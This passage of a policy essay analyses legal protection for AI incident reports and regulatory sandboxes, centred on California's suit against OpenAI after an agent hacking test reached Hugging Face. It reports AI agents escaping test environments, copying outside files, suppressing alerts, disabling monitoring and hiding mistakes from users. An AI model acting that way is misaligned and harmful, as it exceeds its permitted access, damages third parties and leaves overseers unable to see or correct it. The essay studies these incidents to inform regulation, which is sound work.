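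California wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the two companies would owe $400,000 between them, a tiny sum for OpenAI. But a court can count misleading statements instead of incidents. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at only $1,250 per violation.

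California's complaint alleges that OpenAI itself told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had made public and more than outside researchers had found. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), an automated comparison of press coverage, the news outlet NOTUS contrasted the figure with 27 cases that OpenAI had disclosed.

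These figures do not show that OpenAI kept 53 cases secret. The 27 are cases of misaligned behaviour, which can happen without anyone losing control of a model. For example, the six reports that OpenAI published in September included models that hid mistakes from users, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The 80 are the company's own count of losses of control, which nobody outside has confirmed one by one, so they are not necessarily attacks.

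OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Anthropic, Meta and Google have reported break-ins by their models, and the suit names none of them. That may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of misleading the public, which depends on what OpenAI promised about its own tests.

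### Whether candour was punished

A developer's lawyer could easily take California's suit against OpenAI as a warning against candour. AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026) reports that in September, two months before the suit, the company promised to publish cases of misbehaviour from every stage of a model's life, even if they harmed nobody. In October it reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state cites both the October report and the research against OpenAI.

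Other states have used OpenAI's disclosures. In August a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, "based on facts already in the public record". A subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) defines the July intrusion partly by reference to OpenAI's blog post, as it stood on 6 August.

The state replies that OpenAI has disclosed too little. The public first heard of the 80 losses of control from the state's complaint, filed after Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and a subpoena at the start of October (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the Los Angeles Times,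 the state still does not know how many incidents there were, because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them, according to Global News. It had not disclosed the takeover of the German wiki, on the ground that it was not a security incident.

The state has the better argument about the attack itself. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, so OpenAI's silence would not have kept investigators away, and the main allegation concerns how OpenAI ran its tests rather than what it wrote about them. The lawyer's worry is more justified for the reports OpenAI volunteered afterwards. If the company had published nothing about the disabled monitoring, the state might not have known to mention it. A rival that makes a similar discovery can now see that publishing it carries a legal risk and earns no legal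 credit.

A statute can deal with both problems by protecting what a company reports and letting the state demand what the company leaves out. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would not let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security subpoena documents, so the official would depend on what the developer chose to report.

### Five strengths of protection

A developer might tell a state office that its model left a test environment and copied files from a hospital. The table shows how far each form of protection would go in that case, from weakest to strongest, and which forms SB 53's reporting section contains, based on the text in Counsel Stack.

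| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen | In SB 53's reporting section? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Officials passing the report to people who don't need it | A journalist requests it under public-records law | Yes, for summaries of risk from internal use |
| Exemption from public-records law | A journalist, rival or plaintiff obtaining it by request | The state uses it in court | Yes, for incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports |
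| Bar on use as evidence | The state or a plaintiff putting it before a court | They prove the same facts from logs and witnesses | No |
| Reduced penalty | Some or all of the fine | The state orders changes; the hospital sues | No |
| Immunity | Any official punishment for the reported failure | The hospital sues, unless the immunity covers damages too | No |

The office needs both a duty of confidentiality and a public-records exemption. The duty governs what officials disclose on their own initiative, but without the exemption, a records law may oblige them to hand over a document on request, even if the office promised to keep it confidential.

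SB 53 exempts "a report of a critical safety incident" from the records law, but California decided that the Hugging Face attack was not such an incident. If OpenAI had reported the attack to the Office of Emergency Services anyway, it could not have been sure that the exemption applied. Other exceptions in the records law, such as those for trade secrets, might have helped, but a company that reports more than it has to should not need to search for them. The legislature could add one line extending the exemption to any report that a developer makes in good faith, including reports of near misses.

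The exemption also does not keep a report away from the people who can sue. SB 53 lets both the Attorney General and the emergency office send incident reports to other agencies, which implies that the Attorney General may hold them. Before sending one, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, a list that does not include the risk that other developers will stop reporting.

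The FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for incident reports. But the state attorneys general who opt in would receive the reports and could also bring cases, so confidentiality would do little to protect a developer in court.

Congress has gone much further to protect companies that report cyberattacks. CIRCIA, the 2022 law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure, exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests. Courts may not admit as evidence a report or any document the company created solely to prepare it. With some exceptions, federal, state and local agencies may not penalise a company using information they obtained only through its report. These protections don't cover the company's ordinary logs and emails, so an opponent in a lawsuit can still demand them.

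A drafter who bars the use of a company's report as evidence must decide how far the bar reaches. A narrow bar keeps the report itself out of court, but lets an investigator read it, demand the logs and build a case on those. A broad bar also excludes whatever the report led the investigator to find. US law gives the broad version to witnesses it forces to incriminate themselves, because the Constitution protects them. Companies have no such right, so a legislature can choose the narrow version. It should, because under a broad bar a developer could send in a long report early and then argue that the report had led the state to every log it obtained.

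With a reduced penalty, the report can still be used as evidence, but the company pays less. The legislature can also vary the size of the reduction. Immunity removes the penalty altogether. Most of the evidence on how well these stronger protections work comes from aviation and environmental law.

### Pilots and air-traffic controllers

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

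The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA removes the names and sends back a dated slip as proof of the report. If the FAA later learns of the mistake another way and brings a case, the pilot can show the slip. The FAA will waive the fine or suspension, though it may still record the violation.

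The waiver applies only if the pilot filed the report within ten days and the violation was inadvertent. It does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate rule bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes.

The system has received more than two million reports. Nobody has compared it with a control group, and the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. But the volume is good evidence that many people will describe their own mistakes when they can report them to a neutral body without being punished.

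Two features of the aviation system would be hard to copy for AI. First, a pilot who reports to NASA is hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of others, but an official who reads about a model escaping during a very large training run could probably guess which of half a dozen companies was responsible. A frontier AI law would therefore have to protect companies with legal limits instead of anonymity. Second, the waiver protects individuals, who may lose their livelihood over one error, whereas an AI incident report comes from a company that has lawyers and must consider its share price.

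The FAA has a separate programme for airlines that disclose their own violations. In its best-known failure, Southwest Airlines told the FAA in March 2007 that 46 of its aircraft had missed required inspections for fuselage cracks. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, and the airline kept flying the aircraft during the week or so it took to inspect them all. FAA inspectors who objected made the case public, and in 2008 the agency proposed a fine of $10.2 million. An AI developer should likewise lose its protection if it reports that a test environment leaks and then goes on using it.

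Until 2001, Danish air-traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain their reports under the freedom-of-information law. An act passed that year made the reports confidential and exempted controllers and pilots from punishment if they reported within 72 hours. It gave no protection for accidents, sabotage or negligence caused by alcohol or drugs. The act also made it an offence to fail to report or to breach the confidentiality of someone else's report.

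Naviair, the company that runs Danish air-traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with about 15 in the year before the act. Controllers' performance can't have worsened that much in a year, so most of the increase must be incidents of a kind that previously went unreported. It is less certain how much of the increase came from the protection, because Denmark introduced the penalty for not reporting at the same time. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer. The combination still matters to drafters, because a frontier AI law would also impose a duty to report, and in Denmark the duty and the protection worked together.

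### Companies that confess to pollution

Environmental law offers a closer parallel because the reports come from companies. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations. The policy usually reduces only the part of the penalty based on how serious the violation was, and the firm must still pay back what it saved by breaking the rule. Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter and would also have paid $500,000 for the seriousness of the violation. After a full reduction it would still owe the $200,000, so it would gain nothing from breaking the rule.

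To earn the full reduction, the firm must have found the violation through an audit or a similar system for checking compliance. A firm that found it by chance but meets every other condition gets a 75% reduction. In either case, the firm must disclose the violation within 21 days, normally fix the problem within 60, and come forward before the government or an outsider would probably have found the violation anyway. Repeat violations and violations that caused serious actual harm do not qualify.

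*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations firms disclosed under this policy with those the EPA found through normal enforcement. Most of the disclosed violations were minor, and many were failures to file or keep the right paperwork. Firms that audit themselves may have few serious violations, or they may find serious ones and fix them quietly; the comparison can't show which. Either way, the number of disclosures is a poor measure of whether the policy uncovers dangerous problems.

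Disclosure depends on enforcement as well as leniency. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, and if they were offered immunity for the violations they disclosed. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's condition that a firm confesses only when confessing costs it less than the penalty it expects for hiding the violation.

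*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations went on to comply better with the law and perform better on environmental measures than similar facilities that had not disclosed. Regulators also inspected the disclosing facilities less often, which their improvement seemed to justify. Firms already planning to clean up may have been the most willing to disclose, so the study is better evidence that disclosure identifies such firms than that it makes firms improve.

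A penalty discount like the EPA's would do less for frontier AI. Under SB 53's cap of $1 million per violation, a 75% reduction would save a developer at most $750,000, while a single lawsuit over a serious break-in could cost many times that. Limits on how others may use the report will probably matter more to developers than a smaller fine. Pfaff and Sanchirico's result is also a reason not to make reporting voluntary. A voluntary scheme with a discount might bring many disclosures of late documents and minor errors in transparency reports, but few of escapes.

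### The medical-device reports nobody could see

Protection can also keep information from people who need it. Manufacturers of medical devices normally send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a separate report whenever a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could. The FDA puts these reports in a public database, where doctors and researchers can look for patterns.

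From the late 1990s, a programme called Alternative Summary Reporting let the makers of certain devices send some of these reports as periodic summaries instead. It covered well-known problems but not deaths. This was sensible, since it spared the agency from reading thousands of near-identical reports. But the summaries did not go into the public database, and few people outside the agency and the industry knew they existed.

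A Kaiser Health News investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (Jewett, 2019), found that companies had sent at least 1.1 million incidents through the programme since 2016. In the most striking example, the public database held 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. A surgeon who checked the public record would have seen fewer than one report in a hundred. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, released about 5.7 million past reports and later tightened its rules for staplers.

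The duty to report had worked, because the FDA had the information all along. But outsiders didn't, so surgeons couldn't use it to choose a stapler and researchers couldn't notice that the agency had been slow to act. A quarterly list of minor AI escapes could fail in the same way if only the office saw the totals, because outsiders couldn't tell whether it had missed a trend.

The remedy is to protect individual reports and publish aggregate figures. SB 53 takes a first step by requiring an anonymised annual report to the legislature and the governor. A stronger clause would require the office to publish how many reports it receives of each type of failure, how many it investigates and what changes it advises developers to make.

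### Terms for a protection clause

The aviation and environmental schemes all make protection depend on speed. A frontier AI law could likewise tie protection to the reporting deadline, so that a developer required to report within 72 hours would lose it by taking three weeks. The EPA's requirement that a firm come forward before others would have found the problem is harder to apply to AI. OpenAI would have failed it in July, because Hugging Face published first. But an early and detailed report is still useful after the victim has noticed the attack, since only the developer knows what its model was doing. A legislature could keep the bar on evidence for every report that arrives on time, and reserve a reduced penalty for developers that report before anyone else knows.

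Protection should not cover recklessness, meaning that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead without a good reason. The statute can give examples:

- restarting a test in an environment from which a model has already escaped, without fixing it
- switching off a monitor that the company's own safety framework requires
- ignoring a warning from staff that a model has reached outside systems.

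The exclusion should not extend to ordinary carelessness. Almost every escape involves a mistake by someone, so a developer that lost its protection for any mistake would almost never be protected. The state's complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of earlier escapes. Under this rule, OpenAI could lose its protection for ignoring them but not for merely missing them, so a dispute over which it did is likely. The state should have to prove recklessness using evidence other than the report.

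Victims must keep their right to sue. If a model copies a hospital's files, the hospital has lost just as much whether or not the developer reported promptly. Taking that right away would also weaken the developer's reason to prevent the next escape. But a victim can't sue over an attack it has never heard of, and a confidential report may be the only record that connects the attack to the developer. The more confidential the reports are, the more the statute needs a duty to notify victims.

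The facts in a report must also remain available from other sources. A bar on using the report does little harm if the state or a victim can get the same facts from logs, messages and witnesses, but it can defeat a valid claim if the developer has deleted the logs and messages. In their August letter, the State Attorneys General had to ask OpenAI to preserve its records. A statute should require a developer to keep all logs and internal messages about a reported incident for a fixed number of years, and should withdraw the protection if the developer destroys them.

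It also matters who receives the report. NASA's role suggests sending incident reports to a technical office with no power to fine anyone. Illinois instead sends each report straight to the Attorney General. If an attorney general must have access, the law could let the technical office refer cases that show signs of recklessness, and otherwise tell the attorney general only that a developer has filed a report. The attorney general could still open an investigation and demand the logs.

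These protections should not cover what a company tells the public. If a developer says its test environments are secure, a court must be able to compare that statement with the facts, and a company should not be able to protect a misleading blog post by filing a copy with the regulator. Developers would then have a reason to publish less than they report to the regulator. A modest remedy would be to let courts reduce the penalty when a developer publishes promptly and accurately, while still allowing the publication to be used as evidence.

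If the law had included these terms and required developers to list escapes every quarter, the state would probably have learned each quarter which losses of control OpenAI had detected, instead of first hearing of them during an investigation. It could not have used the lists in court, but by the spring it could have seen that agents kept leaving their test environments, asked for the logs and pressed OpenAI to repair the environments before July.

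## Exempting experiments from rules

An exemption lets a company run an experiment that a rule would otherwise forbid or penalise, whereas report protection helps a company after a failure. Before writing an exemption, a drafter has to know which rule forbids or penalises the experiment. Today, usually no rule stops a frontier developer from testing a new model on its own computers. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois require disclosures and rarely forbid a test. For example, OpenAI needed no permission to switch off its models' filters and test how well they could hack.

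Exemptions matter more for other rules. Rules for health, finance and transport often assume that a human makes the decision. The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. A future law might also require approval before a developer trains or releases a model. The expert group that advised Newsom in November wanted to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap could block some research outright unless the law exempted that research.

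| Experiment | Obstacle | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer tests an unreleased model on isolated computers | Usually none, though disclosure duties may follow | Nobody needs to |
| A company lets an AI system renew prescriptions | State rules on who may prescribe | The state, for its own rules |
| A lender uses a model whose refusals it cannot explain | A federal agency's rule and the statute behind it | The agency for the rule, Congress for the statute |
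| A developer checks whether a model will produce child-abuse images | Criminal law | The legislature |
| A model under test enters another company's computers | Criminal law and the owner's rights | The owner, by agreeing beforehand |

A developer might ask for an exemption from the disclosure duties themselves. This would be bad for the public, because the state would know least about the experiments most likely to go wrong. Even SB 53's small exemption for certain evaluations left room for dispute over whether it applied to the Hugging Face attack.

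### The SANDBOX Act from application to renewal

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a bill Senator Ted Cruz introduced in the U.S. Congress, is the most detailed American plan for exemptions. It would let a company apply for a waiver of almost any federal agency rule, including rules required by statute. The company could use the waiver to run a test or supply a product to the public for a limited time. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (the "science office") would run the programme.

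A lender might want to judge loan applications with a model it cannot fully explain. Federal rules require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing that requirement, as Kraus (2026) reports in *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations*. To apply for a waiver, the lender would have to name each rule it wants waived, describe the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them, and explain why the benefits outweigh the risks. The benefits can include new jobs or greater efficiency in the lender's own business, so a plan could qualify without helping any customer.

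The agency must weigh those benefits against three kinds of risk: harm to health and safety, economic damage, and unfair or deceptive practices. The bill defines the risk of economic damage as "tangible, physical harm to the property or assets of a consumer". A wrongly refused mortgage does no physical damage, so the agency could count it only as an unfair practice.

If the lender applied on 1 March, the science office would have 14 days to send the application to the agency. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, until 13 June, and could ask for one extension of 30 days. If the agency missed the deadline, the science office would presume that the agency had no objection, and the office could go ahead.

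A deadline makes sense, since an agency gains little by deciding quickly. But this one could put the weakest conditions on the applications that an overworked agency never read, which the bill's sponsor may not have intended. Before a waiver takes effect, the company must sign a written agreement with terms to reduce the risks described in the agency's recorded decision. If the agency misses the deadline, there is no recorded decision, and the bill doesn't specify where the terms would then come from. The warning the company must give its customers also depends on that record. A drafter can keep the deadline and require the science office to write its own full risk assessment whenever an agency misses it.

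If the agency refused, the lender could appeal to the science office, which would have 60 days to respond and could overrule the agency. The science office could also apply for a waiver itself, and any company could then apply to use that waiver. Kraus points out that if an agency rejected the science office's application, the office could appeal and then decide its own appeal.

The science office would have 45 days after approval to give the lender its agreement. The waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for two years each, giving a maximum of ten years. Renewals would involve little scrutiny. Under the bill, reproduced in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), the agency that made the rule would have no vote, and the science office would have to grant a renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken the agreement and could not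 fix the breach.

If an incident during the waiver causes one of the listed harms, the lender must report it within 72 hours after it "occurs". A lender that discovers the harm on the fifth day has already missed the deadline. The reasonable-belief test in the New York and Illinois laws avoids this problem. The lender must also send general reports on risks, incidents and benefits, including three in the first two years.

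Much of the lender's liability would remain. Consumers keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order, and the company can still be prosecuted for any crime the waiver doesn't name. The company must publicly tell customers that the product may not work as intended and that the company isn't immune from civil claims. The waiver stops the government from enforcing the named rules only while the company follows its agreement. A company that breaks the agreement gets at least 30 days to correct the problem before the science office may revoke the waiver.

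The lender would probably gain less than it hoped, because the bill cannot waive statutes and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself entitles people refused credit to a statement of reasons. A rejected customer could still sue under that act, so the lender would need Congress to change it.

Congress would also receive a yearly list of rules that the science office wanted to amend or repeal. Committees could not hold up the resulting resolution, and a Senate minority could not filibuster it. The office's director could list a rule "for any reason", even if no experiment had tested what happens without it.

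### The argument over the bill

Supporters argue that many rules fit AI badly because they were written for people or simpler software. Kraus cites 2011 guidance on how banks should manage their quantitative models. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to clarify that this guidance does not apply to generative AI. Suspending a rule for a few companies could show more about whether it is needed than another round of public comments would. Delay also harms people, such as stroke patients who would recover better with an AI diagnostic tool.

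The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports the bill, stresses that participants stay liable to consumers and quotes Cruz's assurance that a sandbox is "not a free pass". Cruz added that people who use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". That is true of statutes, but a waiver is meant to exempt its holder from rules that others must follow.

*The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation*, published in September 2026 by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's definitions partly support this charge. A company qualifies if its business model or production method uses AI "in whole or in part", so a factory that schedules its shifts with AI could ask for a waiver of a workplace-safety rule. One application may cover any number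 of rules. If the agency refused, the science office could overrule it.

In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform argues that exemptions for individual businesses invite political favours, with little transparency or oversight. The complaint about transparency is only partly fair, because the science office would have to name every successful applicant in an annual report to Congress and describe any harm to the public. Concentrated power is a more serious problem, because one White House office would promote the programme, hear the appeals, grant the renewals and report on the results.

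A letter on the website of the WGA, the screenwriters' union, complains that ten years is far longer than any pilot could need. Some trials do take years, but a company that has sold a product for a decade without following a rule is no longer running an experiment and has a permanent advantage over competitors that follow the rule.

A narrower bill could keep much of what supporters want. It could require applicants to show that the rule obstructs the use of AI they want to test, send appeals to someone who doesn't run the programme, and cap the number of customers. Each renewal could depend on what the agency learned in the previous term. Kraus adds that the bill as drafted doesn't favour adapting a rule over abolishing it, although self-driving cars, for instance, arguably need new standards.

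The bill has not become law. Cruz introduced it on 10 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee the same day. Legisletter's *S. 2750* showed no later action. The bill will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, and Cruz, who chairs the committee, will then be in the minority. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' Senate majority at 56 to 44.

The idea has support beyond the bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to create AI sandboxes as part of a wider plan to override state AI laws (Reyner 2026, *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws*). Two Republican and two Democratic senators have proposed testing labs inside the financial regulators (FedScoop, *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing*).

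Similar "AI Innovation Labs" then appeared in the CLARITY Act, a bill mainly about cryptocurrency. In Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Congress* (2026), 78 organisations objected that virtually any financial company using AI could ask for a full waiver of civil-rights and consumer-protection laws. They argued that banks already use AI for customer service, lending and trading within the existing rules, which is a fair challenge to claims that a rule prevents experiments. The Senate failed to advance the bill in September, with 49 votes in favour and 50 against, when 60 were needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* attributes the impasse mainly to a dispute over officials' profits from cryptocurrency, so the vote is weak evidence about support for sandboxes.

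### Europe removes the fine and keeps the rule

In the EU's sandboxes, a company and a national authority agree a plan for developing and testing an AI system for a limited time, if appropriate in real-world conditions. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the authorities will impose no administrative fines for breaches of the Act if the company observes the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The company remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties.

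The rule stays in force, so this is a weaker exemption than a SANDBOX Act waiver. A company whose product the AI Act bans would gain little, because it could not sell the product after the trial. The European approach suits a company that wants to comply but is not sure how, perhaps because nobody has yet applied the rule to a system like its own. It also gives the company a reason to follow its supervisor's guidance, since ignoring it puts the protection at risk.

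A good-faith test in one of the AI Act's national sandboxes would probably not excuse a frontier developer from its duties as the maker of a model. The sandboxes are for AI systems, meaning finished products. The Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter and lets the European Commission fine their developers under a separate article.

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, now also lets the Commission's AI Office create an EU-level sandbox for systems that it supervises itself, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). These systems include products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so a frontier developer's assistant could qualify. Smaller companies will have priority.

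The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox, and moved that deadline to 2 August 2027. It also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, companies will have only four months to test such a system there before the duties begin. Until then, companies gain little from a promise not to fine them for breaking those duties, and the main benefit of joining a sandbox early is advice.

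Ahern (2025), a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, studied the member states' early preparations and warned that national differences could lead to "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies look for the authority whose approach suits them best. The authorities' capacity is another concern. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank report on financial technology, which warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. An authority that cannot supervise a test properly would give up its fines and gain very little in return.

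### Utah, Texas and Britain

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it negotiate "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. An agreement can reduce fines or give a company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. Under the 2024 law, an agreement could last 12 months and be extended once for another 12. The office had made only a handful of agreements by early 2026. One of the first was with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers.

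In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor's involvement. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone, and the trial excludes drugs such as opioid painkillers. Regulators of frontier AI could copy this gradual release. A developer might have a person approve every action of a new agent at first, then only a sample, with each step depending on the results of the last. Utah can relax only its own rules, so federal law on drugs and medical devices still applies.

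The Texas programme opened in January 2026 under the state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. A participant may test a system for up to 36 months, and the Attorney General may not bring a case over a state rule that the programme has waived. The programme cannot waive the act's own bans, including its ban on systems intended to encourage suicide. Participants must report every quarter. The agency in charge must tell the legislature each year how many participants the programme has, which will show whether companies want the exemption.

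Britain's government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" in October 2025. Companies would test AI products under supervision in areas such as health care, transport and professional services, while the government temporarily relaxed or suspended particular rules. Nobody could waive certain protections, including those for safety, workers and fundamental rights. Listing these protections in advance is sensible because officials then don't have to bargain over them with each applicant.

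| Programme | What the participant escapes | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| SANDBOX Act (bill) | Enforcement of named federal agency rules | 2 years, then up to four 2-year renewals |
| EU, Article 57 | Administrative fines, if it follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Set in the plan |
| Utah | Whatever the agreement relaxes, such as the size of a fine | 12 months, then one 12-month extension |
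| Texas | Enforcement of waived state laws and rules | 36 months, with extensions for good cause |
| Britain's AI Growth Lab (proposal) | Particular rules that the government relaxes for the trial | Not settled in the proposal |

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on sandboxes comes from finance and concerns how much capital firms raise. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first sandbox for financial firms in 2016 and admitted them in groups. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) used the staggered entry dates to compare the capital firms raised before and after joining, relative to firms that had not joined. Joining increased the amount raised by 15% and the probability of raising any capital by half. Firms that joined were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

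These results are subject to selection bias because the authority chose which firms to admit. It accepted 50 of the 146 applicants to its first two cohorts. Suppose that strong applicants each have a 60% chance of attracting investors and the others have a 20% chance. If the authority admits all the strong applicants and rejects the others, the admitted firms will be three times as likely to attract investors, even if the sandbox has no effect.

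Comparing early entrants with later ones helps because the authority approved both. But a firm may apply when its product is ready, which is also when investors become interested. Even if admission did increase investment, investors may have treated admission as official approval. Some of their money might then otherwise have gone to equally good firms that were not admitted.

No study has measured whether sandboxes make products safer or teach regulators to write better rules, which are the main public reasons for having them. More investment in the participants is not evidence of either, since a product can attract capital and still harm its customers. The case for AI sandboxes therefore rests largely on plausible reasoning, and a legislature that creates one should treat the programme itself as an experiment.

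To learn whether a sandbox improves safety, the authority needs to count incidents per thousand users inside and outside it. If more qualified companies apply than it can supervise, it could choose among them by lottery, which would remove the selection problem. There are too few frontier developers for a lottery to be informative, so for them the authority can write down before each trial what it wants to learn and which results would lead it to keep, change or drop the rule. Without such a record, a company can describe almost any trial that ends without a disaster as proof that the rule was unnecessary.

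Other people also need to be able to learn from the experiments. Under the SANDBOX Act, participants' reports would go to the science office, but participants would not have to publish proprietary information. In the EU, a company's final report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. Publication should be a condition of the exemption, as with a subsidy for experiments. The law could protect trade secrets and still require every participant to publish what it tested, what went wrong and what it changed.

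Economic models of testing also imply that contained tests are better than early releases. The SANDBOX Act would treat the two alike, since a waiver could cover either a contained test or a product offered to the public. A better rule would make waivers for contained tests easy to get and require the test results before allowing any release to customers.

### Tests that would otherwise be crimes

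Some safety tests are illegal however carefully the tester runs them. In Britain it is a crime to make or possess an indecent image of a child, and the law covers realistic computer-generated images. A developer that asks its model for such an image to test its safeguards may commit the offence if they fail. The developer can test the safeguards indirectly, for example by checking whether the model refuses related requests, but that leaves some doubt about what the model can produce.

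In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would give authorised testers a legal defence. Ministers could authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can generate child-abuse images, under conditions set by regulation. The defence would also cover tests for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child-abuse images online, supported the change. It had recorded 426 reports of AI-generated child-abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024.

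This defence is narrower than a sandbox because it protects only particular people for a particular purpose and leaves the offence in place for everyone else. The test can create the material that the law exists to suppress, so the conditions of the defence need to cover who may see the output, how the tester stores and destroys it, and what support the staff receive. The defence only permits the test, so a legislature that considers the test essential must also require it.

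Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* explains that the ban also covers developers whose systems were not built for this purpose, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. The surest way to check whether an output is reproducible is to try to produce it. The EU rule allows for a defence under national law, so whether a developer can safely run that test could depend on the country. A legislature that bans a capability should include a defence for testing in the same law.

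Similar clauses could cover other dangerous tests, such as using restricted biological materials to check a model's advice. Each clause should name the offence that would no longer apply, because a general defence for "AI safety research" would encourage anyone caught with illegal material to claim to be a researcher.

### People outside the experiment

These exemptions all cover only the experimenter's obligations to the government. In 2026, experiments reached companies that had not agreed to them. Even if every federal agency had signed a waiver for OpenAI's hacking test, Hugging Face would have suffered the same attack, and the intrusion would still not have been lawful. Under computer-crime law, the legality of access generally depends on whether the system's owner authorised it, and an agency does not give the owner's permission by waiving its own rules.

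The SANDBOX Act largely leaves out such bystanders. It preserves the right of "a consumer" to sue, but Hugging Face was not a consumer of the product under test. Hugging Face would probably still have kept its claims, because a waiver affects only the agency rules it names. The bill's reporting duty has a bigger gap. It covers harm to a consumer's health and safety, economic damage and unfair practices, and a break-in that copied another company's files might fit none of these. The public warning on the participant's website would not help either, since the victim of an escaped model would have had no reason to visit it.

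Experimenters can often get consent by asking for it. Companies already hire security specialists to attack their networks under contracts that list the computers the specialists may touch. A developer that wants to test a model against real systems could make similar agreements. Consent is harder to get for shared infrastructure. The operator of a public software library can agree to an attack on its own servers, but not on behalf of the thousands of companies that install the library's code, so developers should run such tests on a copy.

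An exemption for risky AI experiments should apply only while the model stays within a list of systems that the developer has stated in advance. Before the test starts, the developer would show that each system's owner has agreed in writing, and have someone outside the project check the barriers. If the model reached anything not on the list, the exemption would be suspended at once, without the 30 days that the SANDBOX Act allows for corrections. The developer would have to stop the test, warn the owner and pay for the damage, and could restart only after an outside check of the repaired barriers. The statute should give the same rights to warning and compensation to anyone the experiment harms, including people who are not customers. It could also require insurance or a deposit, because a small laboratory might not be able to pay for the damage.

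## Limiting lawsuits in exchange for disclosure

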